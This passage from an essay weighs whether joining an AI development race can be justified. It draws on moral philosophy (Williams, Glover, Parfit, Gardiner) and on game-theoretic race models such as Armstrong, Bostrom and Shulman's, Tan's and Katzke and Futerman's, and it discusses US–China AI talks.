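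Race language has not prevented the two governments from talking. Eight days after Bessent ruled out a pause, Curi and Caputo (2026) reported in *Scoop* that he was open to discussing "shared risks" with China. At a summit in Washington later that month, Trump and Xi agreed on a channel for handling AI incidents, according to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel*. In November, Bessent announced a dialogue on superintelligence in which each side would share its methods for testing advanced models before release, Lawder and Freifeld (2026) reported in *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition*. After another summit, he said the leaders had agreed to keep humans involved in military decisions that use AI, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026).

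Bessent says Beijing is willing to talk because America is ahead, an argument he had already made in May, as Lawder (2026) reported in *US, China Are Discussing AI Guardrails to Safeguard Most Powerful Models*. If he is right, racing helped to bring about the talks. But that would also mean China's behaviour depends on what the United States does, which makes it harder to be sure that China would refuse a joint pause. Trump said in September that he was reluctant to add guardrails because he wanted to preserve the American lead. None of the measures announced so far would require either country to slow down, so Bessent's claim that the Chinese won't pause is still untested.

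## Whether "someone else will do it" is a good moral argument

Joining the race could still be wrong even if Bessent is right that China won't pause and Altman was right in 2015 that somebody would build advanced AI whatever he did. A hired killer can truthfully say that the client would have found someone else, but few people think this excuses the murder. Psychologists can test in the laboratory how readily people accept such an excuse, but whether they should accept it is a question for moral philosophy. Philosophers have often discussed it through the example of a scientist offered a job in weapons research.

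### George and the weapons laboratory

The best-known version comes from Bernard Williams. In *Utilitarianism: For and Against* (Smart and Williams, 1973), J. J. C. Smart defends utilitarianism, roughly the view that the right act is the one with the best consequences for everyone's welfare, and Williams attacks it.

Williams imagines George, who has just finished a doctorate in chemistry but is in poor health and can't find work. His wife supports the family, and the strain is harming their small children. An older chemist offers to get him a decently paid job in a laboratory that researches chemical and biological weapons, which George opposes. The older man replies that the laboratory will carry on without him. If George refuses, the job will go to someone without his scruples, who would probably pursue the research with more zeal. The older man made the offer partly to keep that person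 out.

George therefore hears both the replacement argument and the better-hands argument, and the facts behind both are true in the story. According to Williams, a utilitarian has to tell George to take the job and find that answer obvious, but Williams thought it was wrong.

Williams objected to what he called negative responsibility, the idea that I am as responsible for what I fail to prevent as for what I do. If only outcomes matter, it makes no difference whether a weapon comes from George's work or from someone else's. Whether George should take the job then depends on the zealous chemist's plans. If that chemist found a different job, George should refuse this one, but because he is available, George should accept. Williams thought it absurd to ask people to set aside a conviction on which they have built their lives because someone else's projects have changed the calculation. He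 called this demand "in the most literal sense, an attack on his integrity".

Williams used "integrity" to mean that people's actions come from their own deepest commitments. George's reluctance expresses his judgement that the work is wrong, so he can't treat it as just an unpleasant feeling to weigh against his salary. Williams therefore thought a utilitarian would miss the point by counting George's distress as a drawback of the job.

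Williams thought that it can be right to do harm to prevent greater harm. In his other example, a traveller, Jim, arrives in a South American town where soldiers are about to shoot twenty villagers. The captain offers to free nineteen of them if Jim shoots one himself. Williams thought that Jim should probably accept, though he did not think this was obvious. He gave no rule for separating the two cases, but he asked how much it matters that Jim's villagers are real people in front of him, while other possible victims are hypothetical or far away.

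The appeal to integrity is less helpful for judging the founders of AI companies. It gives George a reason to refuse the job because he already opposes the weapons, but it gives no such reason to someone who has always wanted to build the technology. Williams also admitted that such examples restrict a person's options and leave out how the person got into the situation. George can only accept or refuse a job at a laboratory he did not set up, whereas a founder decides whether to create the company at all and could campaign for a treaty instead.

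### Beans, votes and jobs

The Oxford philosopher Jonathan Glover replied to Williams in a 1975 paper, "It Makes No Difference Whether or Not I Do It" (Polish translation, Glover, 2003). As a consequentialist, Glover judged acts by their consequences, so he could not dismiss the weapons scientist's excuse as irrelevant. But he saw that the same excuse would permit someone to run a gas chamber, since somebody else can always be found to take the job.

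Glover distinguished the claim that my act makes very little difference from the claim that it makes none. To test the first, he imagined a hundred armed bandits who raid a village at lunchtime and each steal one of the hundred villagers' lunches. A week later the bandits return with moral qualms. Each plate holds a hundred beans, and they notice that nobody can tell whether a plate has one bean more or less, so each bandit takes one bean from every plate. They leave "pleased to have done no harm" (Glover's wording, reproduced in Futility Closet's *Bean Counting*, 2013), but the villagers have again lost all 10,000 beans.

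Glover concluded that when small acts add up to a noticeable harm, each act counts as a fraction of the harm and not as zero. He called this the principle of divisibility. Each bandit is responsible for taking a hundred beans, or one lunch, on both raids. The principle does not apply to an election, where a candidate who is a thousand votes ahead wins with or without my vote.

The bandit example is a good reply to a company that excuses itself by saying it adds only a little to the danger. Anthropic's 2024 exception for cases where a less careful developer had gone first relied on this excuse. The principle of divisibility counts against the exception if the dangers from several models add up, but not if the other developer has already made nearly all of the harm possible.

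But the bandit example does not refute the argument of George's older colleague. Each extra bandit takes extra beans, whereas only one chemist can have George's job. If he refuses it, the laboratory still does at least as much research. An engineer who takes a vacancy at an AI company is in roughly George's position, but a founder is closer to an extra bandit. When OpenAI was founded in 2015, it joined DeepMind as a second laboratory trying to build AGI.

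Glover did not think it helped to answer the older chemist, as many people would, by asking what would happen if everyone did the same. Following the philosopher David Lyons, he pointed out that a full description of George's act includes the fact that somebody equally qualified would take the job if George refused. If everyone in exactly that position accepted, the result would be no worse than if George alone did. And if we leave out what other people will do, asking the question can lead to terrible decisions. A country facing a nuclear-armed enemy might disarm because the world would be better if every country did, and then be destroyed.

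Glover also considered fairness. He thought it unfair to stop helping to push a car uphill, because the others then have to push harder, but not unfair to skip a vote that nobody needs. *Making No Difference* (2021), Pomona College's course notes on the paper, objects that people who care about fairness think it matters even when nobody has to do more work. In a race, the two views agree. If most developers pause and one carries on, those that paused lose ground, so the developer that carried on has taken advantage of them even by Glover's standard.

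Glover's own answer was to look at the side effects of George's choice. George might find more useful research elsewhere. Taking the job would make weapons work a little more respectable among colleagues who trust him, and refusing on principle would make it a little less so. Refusing would also let him campaign against such work without looking like a hypocrite. If he took the job and secretly worked slowly, he would have to deceive his employer every day, which may make it hard to stay honest in the rest of his life. Glover admitted that side effects will not always rule out taking the job. An obscure chemist with a large family and no other prospects might do more good by accepting it.

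### Harm that people do together

In *Reasons and Persons*, Parfit (1984) imagined a thousand torturers with a thousand victims. Each torturer presses a button that slightly increases the current on every victim's machine. No single press makes anyone's pain noticeably worse, but together the presses cause agony. Parfit argued that an act can be wrong because it is one of a set of acts that together harm people, even if it harms nobody by itself. He reached the same conclusion about two people who shoot a man at the same moment, when either bullet would have killed him. Each shooter can truthfully say that the victim would have died anyway, but it would be absurd to conclude that neither did anything wrong.

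Each company in a race can justify taking part by pointing to the others, and each may be right that the rest would carry on without it. But if they all stopped, the danger would not arise, or would arise later. On Parfit's view, a company can't escape responsibility by arguing that its own withdrawal wouldn't stop the others.

Parfit accepted some excuses of this kind. In another of his examples, a man has unknowingly drunk poison and will die painfully within minutes. A bystander can save someone else's life, but only in a way that kills the poisoned man at once and without pain. Parfit thought the bystander should do it. The poisoned man would have died anyway, which is a good reason here because the bystander had no part in the poisoning and saves a life. A careful company that enters a race may want to see itself as this bystander, but it is more like the second gunman if its entry doesn't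 make anyone safer.

Uncertainty makes it harder still for a company to claim that its entry makes no difference. "Do I Make a Difference?" (Kagan, 2011) discusses a shopper who buys one chicken. Suppose the butcher orders another crate of 25 chickens each time 25 have been sold. Most purchases change nothing, but one in 25 triggers a new crate, so the expected effect of each purchase is one more chicken ordered. A company's entry may likewise leave most of its rivals' decisions unchanged, but there is some chance that it leads one of them to cut short a safety test. The company has to multiply that chance by the resulting harm instead of treating the chance as zero.

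### A test for joining

The same kind of multiplication gives a simple test of the better-hands argument. Suppose that if a newcomer stays out, a rival will lead the race, and the chance of catastrophe is *r*ₒ. If the newcomer leads instead, the chance is *r*ₛ. Let *q* be the chance that the newcomer displaces the rival, and let *a* be the risk it adds by making everyone go faster. If it enters, the total risk is

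*q* *r*ₛ + (1 − *q*) *r*ₒ + *a*.

This is less than *r*ₒ only if

*q*(*r*ₒ − *r*ₛ) > *a*.

The left side is the benefit of having a safer leader, multiplied by the chance of getting one. The right side is the cost of a faster race. Suppose the risk is 20 percent under the rival and 15 percent under the newcomer, which has a one in four chance of taking the lead and adds 2 percentage points by speeding up the race. Entry then gains 1.25 points and costs 2, so a company that really is more careful than its rival has made the world more dangerous. Changing any one of the newcomer's numbers can reverse the result:

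| Newcomer | *r*ₒ | *r*ₛ | *q* | Gain (points) | *a* (points) | Total risk after entry |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| As above | 20% | 15% | 0.25 | 1.25 | 2 | 20.75% |
| Much more careful | 20% | 8% | 0.25 | 3 | 2 | 19% |
| More likely to lead | 20% | 15% | 0.5 | 2.5 | 2 | 19.5% |
| Speeds up the race less | 20% | 15% | 0.25 | 1.25 | 1 | 19.75% |

These figures are only illustrative. Nobody has measured any of them for AI, and people who work in the field disagree widely about the first one alone.

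To justify entry under this formula, a founder has to believe that the newcomer's risk is lower than the rival's by more than *a* divided by *q*, which is 8 points in the first row. If the newcomer is no safer than the rival, as in the pure replacement argument, the left side of the formula is zero and any speeding up makes entry harmful.

George passes the test easily. If he takes the job, his rival certainly doesn't get it, so *q* is 1. He fills an existing post and works less eagerly than his rival would, so *a* is zero or less. He therefore only has to be slightly less dangerous than the other man. These conditions make the older chemist's argument sound persuasive, but the founder of a company can't assume they hold.

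Several newcomers can each pass the test by their own estimates and together make things worse. Suppose four founders each think the risk would be 8 percent under their own company and 20 percent under anyone else. Each expects entering to remove 3 percentage points of risk and add 2, so all four enter. If none of them is any safer than the original rival, and the added risks simply sum, the risk rises from 20 percent to 28. This can happen even if none of them is selfish, as long as each overrates their own carefulness.

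### People who never agreed to the risk

The formula adds up risk but doesn't account for who bears it or whether they agreed. Olle Häggström, a Swedish mathematician, considers both in *Advanced AI and the ethics of risking everything* (Häggström, 2025). He imagines a taxi approaching a bridge that has begun to lift. The driver asks you and the two relatives with you whether to try to jump the gap, which would save five minutes but has a 1 percent chance of killing everyone in the car. You would say no. Häggström compares the driver to Altman deciding whether to release GPT-5, OpenAI's next model at the time.

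He admits that the cases differ. Nobody knows the probability that an AI model will cause a catastrophe, the possible benefits are much greater than saving five minutes, and eight billion lives are at risk instead of four. But the taxi driver asked his passengers first, which AI developers have not done with the people they put at risk. OpenAI released GPT-5 that month and no catastrophe followed, but this is weak evidence that the risk was low, just as it would be if the taxi landed safely on the other side.

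Häggström asks for collective consent, through elections in which AI risk is a central issue and voters understand it. He thought that no country had anything like this. He does not think everyone on earth should have to agree individually. Informed consent in medicine lets each patient refuse, but if everyone had such a veto over large engineering projects, technological progress would stop.

A consequentialist can reply that the public already faces the risk from the rival. If the newcomer lowers it from 20 percent to 19, it has reduced a risk that somebody else imposed, and nearly everyone would agree to that if asked. This is a good reply when the newcomer passes the test. In the first row of the table, though, the company adds to the danger for people who never agreed to it, and it may sincerely believe that it is making them safer. Consequentialists therefore have their own reason to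 want the public asked, since voters and regulators have less cause than a founder to overrate the founder's company.

Passing the test also doesn't make the remaining 19 percent acceptable. The computer scientist Scott Aaronson proposed that people state their "Faust parameter", the highest chance of human extinction they would accept to keep developing AI, and gave 2 percent as his own. Häggström doesn't give a number, but says his is far below the present risk, which he puts in double digits. He also warns against applying such a limit to each new model separately. If every release carried a 2 percent chance of ending the world, the chance of surviving 35 of them would be 0.98³⁵, or about 49 percent.

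### Clean hands

Even a newcomer who lowers the risk becomes one of the people who might cause the catastrophe. Glover discussed this kind of worry as the "Solzhenitsyn principle". In his Nobel lecture, the Russian novelist Alexander Solzhenitsyn said that the lie might come into the world and even rule it, but not through him. People who accept the principle can care about consequences and still think it especially important not to cause bad ones themselves.

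Glover replied that other people may suffer so that we can keep our hands clean. He retold a story from Dostoevsky's *The Brothers Karamazov* about a wicked old woman in a lake of fire, whose one good deed was to give a beggar an onion. An angel holds out the onion to pull her to safety, and other sinners grab hold of her. She kicks them away, shouting that it is her onion, and it breaks. Glover thought we tend to confuse admiring people with approving of their decisions. If Jim says that he can't bring himself to shoot, he has an admirable trait that is too strong for him. If he says he has read an interesting article by Bernard Williams and must preserve his integrity at the cost of nineteen lives, he is behaving like the old woman.

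This is a strong reply in Jim's case, because the nineteen people will certainly die if he refuses. A founder who declines to start an AI company gives up a much less certain benefit. On the first row's numbers there is no benefit to give up, since the world is safer without the company. The charge of self-indulgence only works against people whose refusal leaves someone else worse off.

A person who joins to keep out somebody worse also has a duty to keep checking that the reason still holds. If Rotblat had stayed at Los Alamos after learning that the German project had ended, his original justification would no longer have applied. A consequentialist would agree, because the numbers in the test can change and the calculation must then be updated.

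### Refusal as a warning

A public refusal can itself lower the risk, by showing that someone who could have joined took the danger seriously enough to stay out. If *w* is the amount by which it does so, the newcomer gives up *w* by joining, and the test becomes

*q*(*r*ₒ − *r*ₛ) > *a* + *w*.

In the second row of the table, where entry gained 3 points and lost 2, a warning worth more than 1 point would make refusal the better choice.

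A consequentialist can count all of this as another consequence, which for most people will be small. Williams thought George's position was not public enough for his example to influence anybody. Glover agreed that most people attract little attention, but thought it could matter a great deal if someone like Bertrand Russell stood apart from the crowd. He also described "spirals", in which a small change feeds on itself. When fewer people buy a currency, confidence in it falls, and then even fewer buy it. One scientist's refusal might similarly make the next refusal easier. Glover conceded that people usually can't tell where a spiral will begin or how fast it will go, so *w* is probably the hardest number in the test to estimate.

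The influence of refusing to join also depends on people hearing the reason, and Rotblat's colleagues did not hear his. This influence tends to be largest for the people with the best case for joining. A famous researcher who can raise billions of dollars has a better chance than an unknown one of displacing a careless rival, but would also attract far more attention by refusing. Joining may bring influence too, as its defenders would argue, but they have to show that a leading company can do more to reduce the risk than its founders could have done by staying out and saying why.

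### Convenient reasons

Founders usually estimate these numbers themselves, and they stand to gain money and fame from the answer. Glover considered the objection that most people are not subtle thinkers and tend to favour their own interests, so widespread use of his kind of reasoning might be disastrous. Part of his answer was that consequentialists can consistently keep some of their conclusions secret, which is little comfort when the public bears the risk.

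Stephen Gardiner, a philosopher who writes about climate change, examined a similar argument in *Is "Arming the Future" with Geoengineering Really the Lesser Evil?* (Gardiner, 2010). It defended research into a form of geoengineering that would cool the planet by spraying sulphate particles into the stratosphere to block some sunlight. Defenders admitted that cutting emissions would be far better and that geoengineering was in some way morally wrong. But they argued that because countries were failing to cut emissions, people might one day have to choose between geoengineering and catastrophe. Geoengineering would then be the lesser evil, and it would be available only if scientists began serious research now.

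The better-hands argument has much the same structure. Its defenders often agree that general restraint would be best, predict that it will fail, and conclude that responsible people should prepare the second-best option. Gardiner thought such arguments take too much for granted and obscure what it means to call something an evil. He also thought people should be suspicious of them because of who makes them. Rich countries benefit from delaying emissions cuts, so their citizens will welcome an argument that makes delay look responsible and examine it less carefully than they should. He called this "moral corruption". A founder who could become very rich by building AI has at least as much reason to be suspicious of an argument for building it.

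Gardiner also doubted that research could stay separate from use, because "big projects that are started tend to get done". People want to justify what they have already spent, and a large project creates institutions whose purpose is to promote it. This matters for the entry test because the numbers can get worse after a developer enters. The careful newcomer in the table's second row starts at 8 percent. If competition weakens its precautions and that figure rises to 15 percent, its gain falls from 3 points to 1.25 and no longer outweighs the harm of entering. By then it has staff, investors and customers who want it to continue. Anthropic dropped its unilateral promise to pause less than three years after making it.

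Consequentialists can reply that a biased person can still have a sound argument, and that if everyone who worried about their own motives stayed out, only people who didn't worry would be left in the race. This is true, and Gardiner claimed only that lesser-evil arguments face a burden of proof, not that they always fail. Founders could partly meet this burden by having people with no stake in the company estimate *q*, *r*ₛ and *a*, and by publishing in advance the values at which they would stop.

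## Mathematical models of racing and of warning rivals

Founders who tried to publish such numbers would find it especially hard to estimate how much their entry makes rivals speed up, because each side's speed depends partly on what it expects the other to do. Game theory, the mathematics of choices that depend on other people's choices, solves for both speeds together. The solution is an equilibrium, a set of choices in which nobody could do better by changing only their own.

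These models show what follows from their assumptions, not how real companies or governments behave. But anyone who builds one has to state what the rival wants, what the rival knows and what happens to someone who waits.

### Trading safety for speed

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) presents the best-known model of an AI race, in which *n* teams try to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a capability *c*, drawn at random between 0 and *μ*, and chooses a safety level *s* between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). Precautions slow a team down, so its score is *c* − *s*, and the team with the highest score builds the AI. The AI then works with probability *s* and otherwise causes a disaster.

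A team's payoff is 1 if its own AI works, 1 − *e* if a rival's AI works, and 0 if anyone's AI causes a disaster, where *e* stands for enmity. At *e* = 0 the teams don't care who wins, and at *e* = 1 a rival's success is as bad as a disaster.

Suppose nobody knows how capable any team is, including their own. All the teams then choose the same safety level and each wins with probability 1/*n*. A team that cuts its safety by a small amount raises its chance of winning by that amount divided by *μ*, and winning is worth *se* more than letting a rival win. But the team might have won anyway, with probability 1/*n*, and in that case it has made its own AI more dangerous for nothing. The gain and the cost balance when

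*se*/*μ* = 1/*n*, so *s* = *μ*/(*en*),

or at complete safety if that number is above 1. Adding teams lowers safety because each team is less likely to be the one whose carelessness matters, while the gain from cutting corners stays the same. Enmity also lowers safety. A high *μ* raises it, because skill then decides the race and corner-cutting wins little.

Information changes the result. A team that knows only its own capability takes risks when it is weak. If everyone's capability is public, the leader looks at its lead over the second team. It chooses just enough safety that the second team would gain nothing by cutting precautions to overtake, so a small lead means little safety. The formulas in the paper give these chances of disaster when *μ* is 2:

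| What each team knows | 2 teams, *e* = 1 | 5 teams, *e* = 1 | 2 teams, *e* = 0.5 | 5 teams, *e* = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody's capability | 0% | 60% | 0% | 20% |
| Only its own | 33% | 67% | 19% | 44% |
| Everyone's | 42% | 67% | 23% | 45% |

Ignorance is always safest in this model, but the other patterns have exceptions. When enmity is low and skill matters little, making everyone's capability public is safer than letting each team know only its own. Adding teams can also reduce the risk. If *μ* is 5, enmity is 0.5 and teams know only their own capability, going from two teams to five lowers the risk from 3 percent to 1.3 percent, because only weak teams gamble in that case and a weak team seldom beats four others.

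In 2013 it was reasonable to assume that AI researchers didn't know their own capability, since nobody knew how hard the problem was. Companies now publish test scores with each new model, which puts them closer to the bottom row, though they don't publish everything. *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (2026) models a research race in which rivals see a firm's internal progress only after a delay.

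Openness between rivals is not always dangerous. In the model in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026), companies slow down if they all publish their capability findings at once, because none of them can get ahead. Publishing these findings lets companies catch up with a rival, whereas openness in the model by Armstrong and his co-authors lets teams see how far ahead a rival is.

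In Gan's model, each company gets the whole benefit of arriving earlier but bears only part of the danger its speed adds. With illustrative numbers, three competing companies get through the period of rapid AI progress in 18 months, compared with 69 months under a common rule on research. Restraint by one company does not slow the race at all, because the others still gain as much from speeding up. This supports Anthropic's reason for dropping its unilateral promise to pause, provided that a lone pause would not change what rivals or governments want.

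### How a shared catastrophe changes the payoffs

Arguments about the United States and China usually start from a simpler game, the prisoner's dilemma. *Against racing to AGI* (Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum, 2025) illustrates it with example payoffs. Each country gets 3 if both hold back and 2 if both race. If only one races, it gets 4 and the other gets 0. Each country does better by racing whatever its rival does, since 4 beats 3 and 2 beats 0, so both race and end up worse off than if both had held back.

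They think these payoffs are wrong and change them in three steps. The table shows what one country gets:

| Outcome | Case for racing | Racing is more dangerous | Winning is worth less | Cooperation has benefits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both hold back | 3 | 3 | 3 | 5 |
| It races alone | 4 | 4 | 3 | 3 |
| Both race | 2 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Only its rival races | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The payoff for a mutual race falls because a race raises several separate risks, including misuse of AI, a preventive war and a gradual loss of human control. These risks would remain even if researchers learned to make AI do what its makers intend. A race also undermines safety research. A test that reveals a dangerous model is little use to a developer who would lose the race by stopping, and if development goes twice as fast, researchers have half as long to study each generation of models.

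The payoff for racing alone falls because rivals can steal models or sabotage the project, so a lead may not bring lasting dominance. The payoff for mutual restraint rises because countries that cooperate can share safety methods and are less likely to go to war.

Making a mutual race worse doesn't end the prisoner's dilemma if a country whose rival races still gets 1 by racing and 0 by holding back. The game becomes a stag hunt only when holding back together is better than racing alone. The name comes from hunters who can catch a stag together but may each chase a hare if they doubt the others will stay. In a stag hunt, both countries holding back is an equilibrium, and so is both racing. Someone who thinks, like Bessent, that nothing else matters if China pulls ahead will not accept that winning alone is worth less than holding back together, and so may not see the game as a stag hunt.

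The shared danger can also go directly into the original payoffs. Suppose each country expects to lose *x* from a catastrophe if one of them races and *y* if both do. Racing against a rival that holds back then pays only if

4 − *x* > 3, or *x* < 1.

Racing against a rival that races pays only if

2 − *y* > 0 − *x*, or *y* − *x* < 2.

The best choice in each case depends on how much a country's own decision adds to the danger. If *x* is 2 and *y* is 3, the game is a stag hunt. If *x* is 2 and *y* is 5, holding back is better whatever the rival does. But if *x* and *y* are equal, a racing rival has already created all the danger, so even the prospect of an enormous catastrophe is no reason to hold back. Much of the disagreement between the models comes from this difference between *x* and *y*.

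### How much trust restraint needs

Katzke and Futerman (2024) had already argued in *The Manhattan Trap* that the race to superintelligence, meaning AI far better than people at nearly every mental task, is a stag hunt. They accepted the racers' premise that superintelligence would give its owner a decisive military advantage, but argued that if this is true, the dangers of war, loss of control and dictatorship at home are much greater.

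Their example payoffs are 10 each for mutual restraint, 1 each for a mutual race, 2 for racing alone and 0 for being left behind. If *t* is the chance that the rival holds back, then holding back is better when

10*t* > 2*t* + 1 × (1 − *t*), or *t* > 1/9.

So a country needs only just over 11 percent confidence in its rival. It needs more than 33 percent in the last column of Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum's table, and in a prisoner's dilemma no amount of confidence is enough. Katzke and Futerman conclude that inspections need not be perfect. They also expect the data centres for such a project to be hard to hide, though they admit training spread over many sites could change this.

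The 11 percent figure is sensitive to the payoff for being left behind. Katzke and Futerman assume that states fear being at an enemy's mercy more than anything else, so a payoff of 0 for that outcome seems too high when a mutual race gets 1. If a government valued being left behind at −20 instead, it would need more than 72 percent confidence. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum warn that only the order of their own payoffs is meaningful. The same caution applies here, so the payoffs can show that trust matters but not how much trust is enough.

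Katzke and Futerman also give an example in which racing is the rational choice. An American government thinks it has a 10 percent chance of losing control if it builds superintelligence. It thinks there is a 20 percent chance that China will build it if America doesn't, which it considers just as bad as losing control, so it builds. If inspections or a treaty brought China's chance below 10 percent, the government would do better to hold back. A modest change in the odds reverses the decision in this example, whereas people usually make the replacement argument as though the rival either will or won't build the technology.

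### Racing towards an expected loss

Tan (2025), in *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk*, reached a much bleaker result. In Tan's model two players are close to deploying AGI. The one that deploys first, the leader, pays a cost *I* and wins a prize *V* if the system is safe, which has probability *π*. If it isn't safe, both players lose *D*. When the winner takes everything, the payoffs are

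leader: *πV* − (1 − *π*)*D* − *I*

follower: −(1 − *π*)*D*.

The catastrophe appears in both lines, so subtracting one from the other removes it. Leading is better than following whenever *πV* exceeds *I*, however large *D* is. Tan calls this the "cancellation effect".

Suppose *π* is 0.8, *D* is 100, *I* is 10 and the prize is worth 20. The leader's expected payoff is −14 and the follower's is −20, so each player prefers to deploy first, even though it expects a loss from doing so. A player will rush for any prize above 12.5, but deployment is worth its risk only for a prize above 37.5. Tan calls the range in between the "suicide region". A greater danger widens this region without slowing the players down. If *D* rises to 1,000, deployment is worth its risk only for a prize above 262.5, but players still rush for any prize above 12.5.

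Nuclear deterrence works differently in Tan's account, because a country that doesn't strike first can expect to stay safe. Its payoff from waiting is about zero, which is better than −14, and the more destructive a war would be, the more reason it has to wait.

AI developers could be in the same position if waiting left both of them safe, but Tan's model leaves out the outcome in which neither deploys. A player who waits immediately becomes the follower. Tan defends this by saying that the race is already under way, so a player should expect its rival to speed up. He contrasts his model with one that Abraham, Kavner and Moon built for RAND, in which players decide before a race begins. According to Tan, mutual restraint becomes stable in that model once the expected harm from a catastrophe exceeds the advantage of going first. Tan's result, that the prospect of a shared catastrophe will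 not deter a player from deploying, therefore depends on the assumption that the player is sure its rival is about to deploy.

Tan also adds the better-hands argument to the model. If a player thinks its own system has an 80 percent chance of being safe and its rival's has 70 percent, going first is worth an extra *D* × 0.1. With *D* at 100, that is 10, enough to cover the cost of deployment, so the player would rush to deploy even a system with no commercial value. Its incentive to hurry grows with its fear of a catastrophe. If its belief is right and the rival is about to deploy, hurrying lowers the risk. But two rivals can each believe their own system is safer, and they can't both be right.

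Tan argues that a limited disaster would not slow this race even if it frightened everyone, because it would raise *D*, which cancels out. It could even speed up a player that believes it is the safer one. Tan instead prefers two remedies that change the payoffs. One is a deposit that a company forfeits if it deploys a system without safety certification. Removing the problem entirely would take a deposit twice the cost of the catastrophe, which Tan admits is impossible in practice. The other is a promise to share the prize with the loser. With the numbers above, a 40 percent share would remove the incentive to deploy too early. Enforcing the promise would take a court or treaty strong enough to bind whoever had just built the most powerful technology in the world.

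### When self-interest favours a pause

Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues (2026) argued in *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* that a moratorium on superintelligence could be in each country's own interest. Two of them work at the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns for a ban on superintelligence until scientists agree it can be developed safely, and another is Leonard Dung, so the paper is not an independent check on the stag-hunt argument. But it includes its formulas, so readers can see where the result comes from.

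Two countries each choose whether to race or pause. The chance of catastrophe is 15 percent if the winner raced and zero if it paused. A country gets 1 for winning safely and −*C* if a catastrophe happens. If the winner takes everything, losing safely is worth 0, so *C* measures how much worse a catastrophe would be than losing, as a multiple of the value of winning. A country that pauses while its rival races can still win, but is less likely to.

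Two evenly matched countries should pause once *C* is above these values:

| Assumptions | If the rival pauses | Even if the rival races |
|---|---|---|
| Winner takes everything, little uncertainty about the technology | 1.6 | 8.9 |
| Winner takes everything, more uncertainty | 0.8 | 2.2 |
| Loser keeps 30 percent of the prize, little uncertainty | 0.8 | 5.9 |

In the top row, both countries race if *C* is below 1.6. Between 1.6 and 8.9 they are in a stag hunt, and above 8.9 each should pause whatever the other does. Anyone who thinks human extinction would be ten times as bad as losing to China puts *C* above 8.9. Armstrong and his co-authors in effect set *C* at zero, since a disaster in their model is never worse than a rival's victory at full enmity.

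One country may also be ahead of the other. If the leader would win nine times out of ten when both make the same choice, and *C* is 2, the leader should pause even if its rival races, because it will probably win anyway. The country behind should race even if the leader pauses, because its only real chance of winning is to cut corners. Neither the prisoner's dilemma nor the stag hunt includes this case, in which the weaker country would be harder to persuade to pause.

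The result depends heavily on a paused country's chance of winning. When evenly matched countries both race, the risk of catastrophe is 15 percent. If one of them pauses, it still wins 18 percent of the time, and wins safely, so the risk falls to about 12 percent. For a large enough *C*, that drop outweighs the better chance of winning that comes from racing. But a country that had stopped work could hardly win. If its chance of winning is zero, pausing leaves the risk at 15 percent, *C* cancels out, and racing is better against a rival that races, as in Tan's model. The moratorium that Roussel and colleagues model is closer to slow, careful development, so their case for adopting one alone does not apply to stopping work.

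These assumptions explain why the models disagree:

| | Tan | Katzke and Futerman | Roussel and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| If one side holds back, the other | Deploys anyway | May hold back too | May hold back too |
| Catastrophe compared with losing | Makes no difference to the choice | Equally bad, in their example | Can be much worse |
| Holding back alone | Does not lower the risk | Leaves a country at its rival's mercy | Lowers the risk a little |
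| Result | Both race | Depends on trust | Depends on how bad a catastrophe seems |

The paper's forecast is weaker than its mathematics. Roussel and colleagues argue that a moratorium is becoming more likely because people increasingly fear losing control, and they cite opinion polls, Biden's 2023 order on AI safety and the founding of government safety institutes. But Trump has since cancelled that order. Roussel and colleagues are right that countries act on how bad they think a catastrophe would be, even if they are mistaken. If a government lowers its estimate of that harm, *C*, from 2 to 1, it moves from a stag hunt to a race, although the technology is no safer. A reassuring justification could lower the estimate in this way if officials believed it.

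### Whether the incentives are a race

None of these papers measured what companies or governments stand to gain and lose. Grace (2026), in *AI as a Trojan horse race*, challenges the common inference that racing must be in AI companies' interest because they are racing. Grace asks whether AI really is an arms race or people are just racing. Chess champions who play hard at an event where all the prizes are for checkers are playing chess, but they are not in a chess tournament. For AI, Grace imagines cities hurrying to drag wooden horses through their own gates before their enemies do the same, without knowing whether the horses hold treasure or soldiers. In that situation, another city's haste is a poor reason to pull in a horse.

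The payoff tables show that two countries can race for different reasons, which call for different remedies. An observer who sees only that both are racing can't tell which reason applies. They may be in a prisoner's dilemma, where racing is each one's best choice, and then somebody has to change the payoffs, for example with penalties. They may be in a stag hunt and not trust each other, in which case they need ways to check on each other. They may also have misjudged the danger, so that racing isn't in their interest at all, and better evidence might be enough to stop them.

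Grace points out that two common arguments work only if the incentives themselves form a race. One is that winning is so important that a company may impose heavy burdens on other people, and the other is that asking rivals to slow down is pointless because they are bound to want to win. The replacement argument has the same weakness. It assumes that a rival has almost no chance of holding back, and people who make it usually cite the rival's speed as evidence, but a rival in a stag hunt would also move fast if it feared that others would not hold back.

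Incentives may also differ between a company and its country. In an essay in Time, Grace wrote that most people may not care whether Meta beats Microsoft, while researchers and investors who want fame and fortune might care a great deal. A founder who would get very rich by winning has more to gain than most people, but the same to lose if a catastrophe kills everyone. Companies could therefore be in a prisoner's dilemma even if their countries are not. Governments would then have a reason to stop a race that no company would leave on its own.

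### Warnings that a rival may not believe

In a stag hunt, a company that finds evidence of danger has a reason to share it with its rivals, since they might slow down too. But the rivals have a reason to doubt the evidence, because the company gains if they slow down. *A model of early warning systems in an AI race*, a paper from the 2026 International Conference on Machine Learning, examines this problem. In the model, two companies each have a system for detecting danger, and each sees only its own results. Each company decides whether to start a costly safety project and whether to show its evidence to its rival.

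The model has two main results. First, companies that fear losing their place set too high a threshold of risk for acting, so even compelling warnings do not lead them to act together. The paper calls this a hysteresis trap, after the effect in physics where a magnet stays magnetised once the magnetising force is removed. Second, if a company shares only the evidence that makes a danger look severe, its rival learns to discount everything it shares.

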